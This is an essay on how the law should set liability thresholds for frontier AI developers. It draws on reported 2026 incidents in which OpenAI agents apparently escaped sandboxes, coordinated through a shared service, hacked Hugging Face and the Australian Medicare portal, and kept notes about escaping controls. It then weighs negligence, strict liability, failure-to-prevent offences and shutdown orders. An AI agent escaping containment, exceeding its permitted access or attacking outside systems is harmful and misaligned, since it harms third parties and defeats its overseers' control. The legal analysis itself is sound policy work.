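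A jury could reasonably decide for either side on these facts. In a British safety prosecution, the same evidence could justify a higher fine. Neither of England's manslaughter offences could apply, because nobody died.

Getting a single setting wrong at Anthropic would normally be ordinary carelessness. Repeating the mistake for months, or running hacking tests with nobody responsible for checking the settings, would be closer to gross negligence. Anthropic's records should show which of these happened.

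### Recklessness

Recklessness in the usual sense depends on what OpenAI's staff knew, and the June alert is the most useful evidence of that. The responders knew that agents were communicating through a shared service and using it to move around the network. But they may have seen this as a nuisance inside OpenAI rather than a danger to other companies.

The team that noticed forbidden internet access in May knew the other relevant fact. Anyone who knew both facts should have realised that the agents might attack an outsider. OpenAI's report does not identify anyone who knew both, and a court might refuse to combine what different employees knew.

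The plaintiffs allege more than this. California claims that OpenAI ignored signs of an escape, and LASST, a legal non-profit, alleges in its own suit that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls LASST's suit "without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

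Staff messages from 27 June and from 5 to 7 July would probably decide the matter. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls. Those notes would count towards recklessness only if a member of staff had read them before the attack. Under the broader civil test in *Safeco*, a claimant could win without proving this if the risk was obvious enough.

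Anthropic's explanation suggests that the company was not reckless, because someone who misconfigures a test usually believes that it is safely contained. That conclusion would change if an employee had noticed the mistake and let the test continue.

### Could the companies prove that they took reasonable precautions?

California has no offence for AI evaluations that puts the burden of proof on the company, as British safety law does, so the question is hypothetical. It still shows how much the burden of proof matters.

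OpenAI would probably fail. It could show that it had several layers of protection and that the agents had to find unknown flaws to get past them. But it left out some easy precautions. It could have required staff to stop any evaluation while they investigated a takeover. It also had a system for monitoring agents' reasoning, but used it mainly on the agents its programmers worked with rather than on research tests.

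After the attack, OpenAI tried giving the models the instructions and surrounding software from its products. In early experiments, this reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI would have to explain why it had not tried this earlier. It could object that such instructions might hide the capabilities the test is meant to measure, but a model can be told to leave outside systems alone and still try its hardest on the assigned target.

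The claimant has the burden of proof in a negligence claim, so gaps in the evidence help the developer. If nobody can explain why on-call staff let the June run continue, the claimant may fail to prove that the decision was careless. That gap would count against the company if it had the burden instead. Anthropic would similarly have to produce a record showing that someone had checked its test settings, and a sincere assurance that staff normally did so might not be enough.

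### After the first warning

According to its report, OpenAI tightened limits on internet access after July, strengthened isolation for risky tests and widened its monitoring of agents' reasoning. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August it was still building a tool to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responded.

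On 20 September, an agent in a training run allegedly escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

This second escape caused far less harm than the first, but OpenAI had less excuse for it, because it could no longer call an escape unexpected and had set itself a 30-minute limit. If that limit applied to the alert, two hours clearly exceeded it. A court would need to know how severe the alert was, whom it reached and what they did in that time. Fast detection would count in OpenAI's favour.

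The September incident would be a weak basis for a damages suit because there was hardly any loss. It might be a stronger case than July's for a regulator that can punish a company for creating a risk, since the regulator could compare OpenAI's written rule with its logs. OpenAI responded by saying it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

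A warning to one developer also reaches its competitors, so any company that ran a hacking test in August without checking its containment had less excuse than Anthropic had in April. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it disclosed a fourth incident. This incident would be much more damaging if it happened after the July disclosures than if it was an older breach that Anthropic found while reviewing its records.

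An earlier incident is a warning only if the developer knew about it. If OpenAI did not notice its agents on the German wiki before July, that incident could not have warned it of the danger. But that would raise the question of how OpenAI could miss 18,000 posts by its own agents.

Critics doubt that the companies' own reforms are enough. Infostart's *Próbaperek* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led safety work at OpenAI, resigned and then criticised its approach to safety testing in *The Atlantic*. Security specialists quoted in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) said that OpenAI's report left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt. The lack of agreed standards also makes gross negligence harder to prove. OpenAI told California that every major lab has identified the same challenge. That may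 be true, but it makes later escapes easier to foresee.

### What an outside investigation needs

The investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, gives an idea of the work involved. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, along with the contents of the main message board. They also used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

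Even so, they had about 70 transcripts to review for each person-day on site, and every transcript was extremely long. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". A claimant's expert with a few weeks and an ordinary budget could not repeat this work.

The investigators also needed more than the single two-day visit OpenAI had planned. After they questioned how it had chosen the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set of transcripts. They did not learn until the third visit that a term they had taken for a phase of the agents' project was an agent's name.

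OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash.

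The investigation's limited scope is the larger limitation for deciding liability. OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own response and its planned reforms. The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's staff behaved reasonably in June and early July. Judging that would require interviewing the on-call staff and the people who approved the restart, and reading their messages from the time.

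State authorities can demand such records but may not get them quickly. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted letters (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to share information.

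## Where should the threshold for liability be set?

Legislators and scholars have proposed thresholds ranging from liability without fault to criminal penalties for recklessness. None of the proposals was law in early December 2026. They also differ in who has to prove fault, and several apply only after serious harm.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful the developer was. Courts already apply this rule to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) explains Gabriel Weil's argument that developing frontier AI belongs in the same class. Under Weil's rule, Hugging Face could recover its losses by proving that OpenAI's agents had caused them, no matter how good OpenAI's sandbox was.

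The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a narrower model bill, which legislators can copy. A developer would be strictly liable only if its frontier model caused one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

- 100 or more deaths
- serious injuries to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
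- $1 billion or more in property damage.

Victims could recover the full amount from any developer that helped build the model. A developer that published a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that make other companies cover a developer's liability. One large provider's terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a note by the law firm Dickinson Wright.

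The institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but victims would still have to show which model harmed them. The rule also does not apply to a bad safety case that has not yet led to a catastrophe.

### Negligence

*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) favours negligence because it makes courts examine the people who design, test and maintain AI systems. Choi thinks strict liability works best when a company knows how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, because the company must then prevent it or pay damages. If developers do not know how to prevent the harm, strict liability only penalises them for building the system.

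Choi describes two versions of the negligence standard. Reasonable care allows a court to find that a whole industry has been careless. Customary care, which American courts apply to doctors and lawyers, makes a developer liable only if it departs from an established practice in its field. Choi thinks customary care is arguably a better fit for AI while experts still disagree about methods. But customary care would let a handful of companies set their own standard, as the earlier discussion of custom showed.

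The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would let people sue when an AI system harms them. A developer would be liable if its "failure to exercise reasonable care" caused the harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025). In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of another federal bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

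Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of AI's benefits to people other than the developer. But he does not think lawsuits are enough, so he calls for government bodies or neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating their models' risks properly.

### Recklessness or missing safeguards

In September 2026, Hawley proposed making companies liable when they design AI agents "in a reckless fashion", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Senator Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, is stricter than that phrase suggests. MeriTalk reports that it has two triggers:

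- An **operator** is liable if it knowingly runs an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A **developer** is liable, in civil and criminal law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The threshold for a developer's liability is much closer to negligence than to recklessness. A developer could be guilty without realising the danger, and apparently without departing grossly from proper care. For example, a developer that never tested its model for hacking skills could still have had "reason to know" about them if its previous model was already good at hacking.

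If the bill's trigger for operator liability applies the word "recklessly" to the AI agent, a court will have to decide whose recklessness counts, because the law does not recognise a state of mind in software.

Murphy says the heads of AI companies would face prison under the bill. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer that commits or attempts a hacking offence. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a careless test for biological risks. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, according to Dickinson Wright.

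### Failure to prevent harm

A failure-to-prevent offence is a crime that an organisation commits when a specified harm or crime occurs, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. Slabe, a researcher who helped to introduce workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, models his proposal on a British offence, in section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which punishes large organisations for fraud they did not prevent. A prosecutor has to prove that:

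1. The organisation is large, which the Act defines by its staff, turnover and assets.
2. A person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, committed fraud.
3. That person intended to benefit the organisation or its clients.

The organisation is then guilty unless it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud or that it was reasonable to have none. The prosecution does not have to show that any senior manager knew about the fraud.

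This offence would not cover a rogue AI agent, because software cannot commit fraud in law. Slabe therefore replaces the human crime with harm. Under his version the prosecution would have to prove that:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it only inside the company.

The company would have a defence if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Those precautions would have to guard against the system causing harm itself and against it helping or encouraging someone else to do harm.

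The burden of proof makes a large difference. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer's precautions were unreasonable. The jury would have to acquit if the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable. It would convict under Slabe's offence, because the developer had not shown that its precautions were probably reasonable.

Slabe's offence also removes the hardest step in proving causation. The prosecution would have to connect the AI system to the harm, but would not have to show that a better evaluation would have prevented the harm.

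Slabe considers a simpler change, proposed by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in which courts would treat an AI system like an employee, so that its conduct counted as the company's. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on the quality of its safeguards. A court would also have to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour, which might be hard to prove.

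Slabe leaves the harm threshold open. No incident so far would meet a threshold of $1 billion, while a threshold of $10,000 would let prosecutors bring a criminal case over an ordinary software failure. The parties would also dispute what "reasonable" means for elicitation and test design, as they would in a negligence claim, except that doubts would count against the developer.

An Australian government review has suggested a similar offence. The government ordered the review after OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal, and published the recommendations on 10 November. According to Information Age, the offence would apply when a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the harm. Because this wording makes the company's failure part of the offence, prosecutors would normally have to prove that failure, unless the statute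 expressly moved the burden to the company.

The review also suggests criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which could apply even without harm. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations, but this one is only that agencies "consider options" for reforming the criminal law. Ministers plan to introduce their AI standards in Parliament in 2027. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, says the government has not decided how large the penalties will be or whether directors will face them personally.

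Australian police have not opened a criminal investigation into the Medicare incident. They said nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Daily fines and a signature

A proposed amendment to New York's law, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would apply the maximum fines to each day of a violation, according to the news site PYMNTS. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat violation, so a repeat violation that lasted 30 days could cost $90 million.

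For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a daily fine of $3 million is about 5% of one day's revenue. The fines would reach the $600 million maximum under the EU's AI Act only after 200 days in breach. Daily fines would still be much harder to ignore than a single payment and would give the company a reason to correct the breach quickly.

Daily penalties suit some deficiencies better than others. If a company fails to file a report, the violation continues every day until it files. It is less clear how long the violation lasts when a test is badly designed. The count could run until the developer withdraws the model or repeats the test, or it could cover only the day the developer published the result. The bill would need to specify which.

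RAISE Act 2.0 would also require annual outside audits and require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. Since 2002, American law has similarly required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. Signing AI filings would prevent the most senior people from claiming that nobody had told them what the documents said. Whether an officer who signed carelessly should also be liable is a separate question.

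New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### Orders to stop a model

An order to stop can depend on the danger rather than on anyone's fault. Anthropic's federal bill, still an early private draft in November, would reserve such orders for near-term risks of a catastrophe. According to Baker Botts, the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could request an order, from a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

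The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or slow a model the department considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). A judge is a useful check on officials who might act from political motives. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days, so a court would have to be ready to rule within hours.

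California published its own recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could order an emergency shutdown if a system posed an imminent danger and its developer could not or would not contain it (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The recommendations would also let the state license auditors and cut the deadline for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

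The baseline standards could matter more for liability than the shutdown power. Once the state specifies what a competent test must include, a court can compare a developer's work with a written rule. The rule's usefulness will depend on how specific it is.

*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on 1 December that Governor Gavin Newsom planned an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for these laws. Four lawmakers had drafted bills. The new legislature meets for only about two hours on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, when Xavier Becerra becomes governor. Legislative expert Chris Micheli thought an earlier special session unlikely (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on standards, verification, incident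 reporting and "real shutdown authority".

| Proposal | Trigger | Is harm necessary? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | A frontier model causes a catastrophe | Yes | Template for legislators |
| AI LEAD Act | Lack of reasonable care | Yes | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developer lacks reasonable safeguards, or operator's agent recklessly causes damage | Mostly; attorneys general can sue over attempts | Announced in October |
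| Slabe's offence | Serious harm, unless the developer proves reasonable precautions | Yes | Published proposal |
| Australian review | Failure to take reasonable steps, or an "egregious" breach of the rules | Not for an "egregious" breach | Government considering options |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | Each day of a violation | No | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of a catastrophe (for an order to stop) | No | Private draft |
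| California's recommendations | Imminent danger that the developer does not contain (for an order to stop) | No | Bills in preparation |

The federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Members of the UK House of Lords have proposed amendments about risk assessments for chatbots. Depending on its wording, a duty to assess risk could make a missing assessment punishable in itself.

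### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. A better evaluation programme would cost $200 million and reduce the chance to 0.4%. The programme would be worthwhile for society because it would prevent $1 billion of expected damage.

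Under strict liability, a disaster would cost the company its whole $50 billion whether or not it had paid for the programme. Paying would reduce its own expected loss by only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to spend $200 million.

Under negligence, the company avoids all liability if it pays for the programme. That saves it 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the programme is worth buying. The economist Steven Shavell described this advantage of negligence in 1986, but the advantage depends on courts recognising careless work. If victims could prove negligence only half the time, the saving would fall to $125 million and the company would skip the programme.

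This is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's bill, which reserves strict liability for the disasters most likely to bankrupt a developer. Weil would add punitive damages, so that a developer whose model caused a small accident would also pay for the much larger disaster it had risked. Compulsory insurance could also help, since insurers would charge careless companies more. But insurers have little data on such disasters and, like developers, cannot cover unlimited losses.

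The threat of prison still deters executives when the company has no more assets to lose. A regulator that can stop a dangerous release avoids the problem. So for very large risks, the choice between strict liability and negligence matters less than whether someone can act before the disaster.

### Would companies stop looking for dangers?

Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage developers from investigating risks. This disincentive is strongest under a rule that punishes a company only for what it actually knew. Hawley's September description of his plan had this weakness, because prosecutors could charge companies that "know" what their agents can do. The October bill adds "reason to know," which removes some of the advantage of ignorance.

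Under strict liability, a developer's liability does not depend on what it knew. But the developer still benefits if nobody can trace the harm to its model, so it may be reluctant to keep detailed logs of what its users do.

A failure-to-prevent offence gives a company a reason to keep records, because it cannot prove that it took reasonable precautions without them. But while its lawyers will want to keep proof that it ran tests, they may be much less keen to keep an email in which an engineer calls those tests useless. A duty to keep all raw test results would give companies less room to be selective.

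### Protection for prompt disclosure

Companies may also keep quiet about incidents if a report could become evidence against them. OpenAI's agents entered the Australian Medicare portal in June, but the government heard about it only in September. An Australian parliamentary committee has recommended wider "limited use protections", which would restrict when authorities can use information from a company's voluntary report in enforcement action against it. The government's review recommended exploring similar protections. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement of the new regime did not mention them.

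In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not impose a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the regulator has found in violation during the previous five years.

Without such protection, a company can be convicted after reporting its own misconduct. New management at Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment company, discovered that a former director had agreed to pay bribes, investigated, and reported the matter to the police. Prosecutors charged the company with failing to prevent bribery, and a jury convicted it in 2018. The company was dormant by then and the judge imposed no punishment, but another company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that reporting had not helped.

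Protection for AI developers should probably prevent an incident report from being used against the developer that filed it, but still allow the incident to be investigated. A regulator could still fine the developer on the basis of its logs or an employee's testimony, and victims could claim damages. Without that limit, a developer could run a reckless test, report the consequences promptly and escape any penalty. The protection should also not apply if the developer reports only after an outsider has found the problem.

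The law should tolerate some errors in early reports. Two days after an incident, a developer may honestly believe that its agents reached one company when they had reached four. If it could be fined for every inaccuracy, it would write as little as possible. The law could penalise only knowing or reckless falsehoods in a first report, and require the developer to correct other mistakes as soon as it finds them.

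### Paperwork and fair warning

Any rule that rewards good procedures also rewards documents that describe them. A developer preparing to argue that it took reasonable precautions might spend more on policies, training certificates and outside consultants than on harder tests. Certification could make this worse, because an executive who is nervous about signing may first ask many subordinates to sign statements of their own.

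In the Skansen case, the company argued that its procedures were adequate because it was small, its policies required honesty, and its staff did not need a detailed policy to know that bribery was wrong. The jury did not accept this. That is somewhat reassuring, because a jury might likewise look past an AI developer's handbook and ask who read the transcripts. But a false invoice is easier to understand than a weak evaluation, and an impressive set of documents could persuade jurors who cannot judge the tests.

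Vague standards such as "reasonable precautions" can also fail to give companies fair warning of what the law requires. The UK reduced this problem for the fraud offence by giving companies guidance and time to prepare. Parliament passed the offence in October 2023, the government published its guidance in November 2024, and the offence took effect in September 2025. Under the guidance, organisations should assess their risks in writing and keep the assessment under review, and having no risk assessment will rarely be considered reasonable.

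Another approach is to list the worst practices, as regulators and security organisations have started to do in cybersecurity. Choi thinks AI needs a similar list. Experts who disagree about how much elicitation is enough may still agree that nobody should treat refusals as proof of inability, or restart a hacking test before finding out how the agents escaped. A published list would give developers fair warning about these practices without requiring agreement on the best ones. But a company could avoid everything on the list and still do poor work.

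### The cost to useful work

Strict liability can keep a worthwhile model off the market. Suppose a carefully tested model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, including $1 billion in earnings for its developer, but would also cause $2 billion in expected harm. Releasing it would leave society $8 billion better off. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so it would expect to lose $1 billion and would not release the model. Under negligence, it could release the model without being liable for the harm because it had taken proper care.

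With different figures, strict liability gives the better result. If the total benefits were only $1.5 billion, the release would leave society $500 million worse off. A careful developer could still make money from the release under a negligence rule, unless a court held that releasing the model was itself careless. The dispute between Weil and Ramakrishnan therefore depends partly on how much of AI's benefit goes to people other than developers and how much danger remains after careful testing, neither of which is known.

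Slabe sides with Ramakrishnan on the first of these. Activities that usually attract strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, have a narrow purpose, so society loses little if companies do less of them. AI has far more uses. He accepts strict liability for compensation, but he would not convict a company that could show it had done everything right. He argues that convicting such a company would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express, and could deter useful innovation.

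The magazine *Reason* argued that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation on similar grounds. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that a Senate hearing on AI agents on 30 September ended without agreement. Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's voluntary alternative because a company could stop feeling "morally bound".

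The cost argument is strongest against strict liability and against orders to stop a model on weak evidence. It is much weaker against penalties for hiding a test result, since society gains very little from letting companies hide results.

### Bad process when nobody is hurt

Choi compares a careless developer to a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence because nobody was injured. If the law relied entirely on damages, two developers that skipped the same test could face very different consequences because of luck.

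Penalties that depend on harm also have to be very large. If only one careless release in 1,000 leads to provable harm, a penalty imposed only after harm must be 1,000 times as large as a fine imposed on every careless release to have the same expected cost. A $5 million fine would then correspond to a $5 billion penalty, which some developers could not pay.

Penalizing companies for flaws in their evaluation process can punish them for trivial errors. Most large evaluations probably contain errors, so a regulator looking for violations would find them in most of them. Companies would then concentrate on avoiding the errors that are easiest for the regulator to count. A regulator can limit this problem by ordering a correction first and reserving fines for errors that affected a release decision.

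Criminal penalties that apply even when no harm has occurred should cover a narrower range of conduct. The Australian review's word "egregious" could be as hard to apply as "gross", but a statute could define it by conduct that is easier to identify, such as hiding a breach, repeating it after a warning or continuing a test that the regulator has ordered the company to stop. British safety law goes further by making it an offence to expose people to risk. This approach works better where inspectors already know what good practice is.

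### Different thresholds for different deficiencies

Most of these arguments apply only to some deficiencies, so a single threshold would be either too strict for honest mistakes or too lenient for lies.

**False or misleading safety cases** can have the lowest threshold. A developer needs no scientific consensus to know that it should not leave out a failed test, so it already has fair warning. A knowing or reckless falsehood about a serious danger could be a crime even if nobody was hurt. A civil penalty with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, as in SB 53, seems sufficient for a careless falsehood. An officer's certification helps because it identifies someone who had a duty to check.

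**Missing work** is a good fit for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, as long as the penalty is civil. Slabe accepts strict liability for a developer that misses a reporting deadline or releases a model without a required audit. Daily fines are also suitable because the company can end them by doing the work. Strict liability would also suit a developer that departs from its own framework, but a heavy fine for every departure would encourage developers to make vaguer promises. California's proposed baseline standards would reduce this problem because a company could not weaken them by rewriting its framework.

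**Poor judgement** needs a higher threshold, because competent evaluators still disagree about methods. A regulator could order better tests whenever a safety case did not support its conclusion, without accusing anyone of carelessness. If someone was hurt, ordinary negligence could be enough for damages. A criminal conviction would need either a gross failure, or serious harm for which the developer could not show that it took reasonable precautions. The second option, Slabe's offence, is considerably harsher, because a developer could be convicted for an ordinary lapse that happened to cause serious harm.

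Liability for **outdated work** should depend on timing. After someone publishes a way around a model's safeguards, the developer should have a short period to reassess the model. If it hasn't done so by the end of that period, the missing reassessment can be treated like any other missing work.

Companies would try to exploit the boundaries between these thresholds. If the law punished a missing evaluation automatically but judged a poor one leniently, a developer could run a few easy questions on the day of release and claim to have evaluated the model. Legislators would therefore have to specify what an evaluation must include at minimum and treat anything less as a missing evaluation. These requirements could be modest. For example, developers could be required to test the released version of the model, record every run and state which result would have stopped the release.
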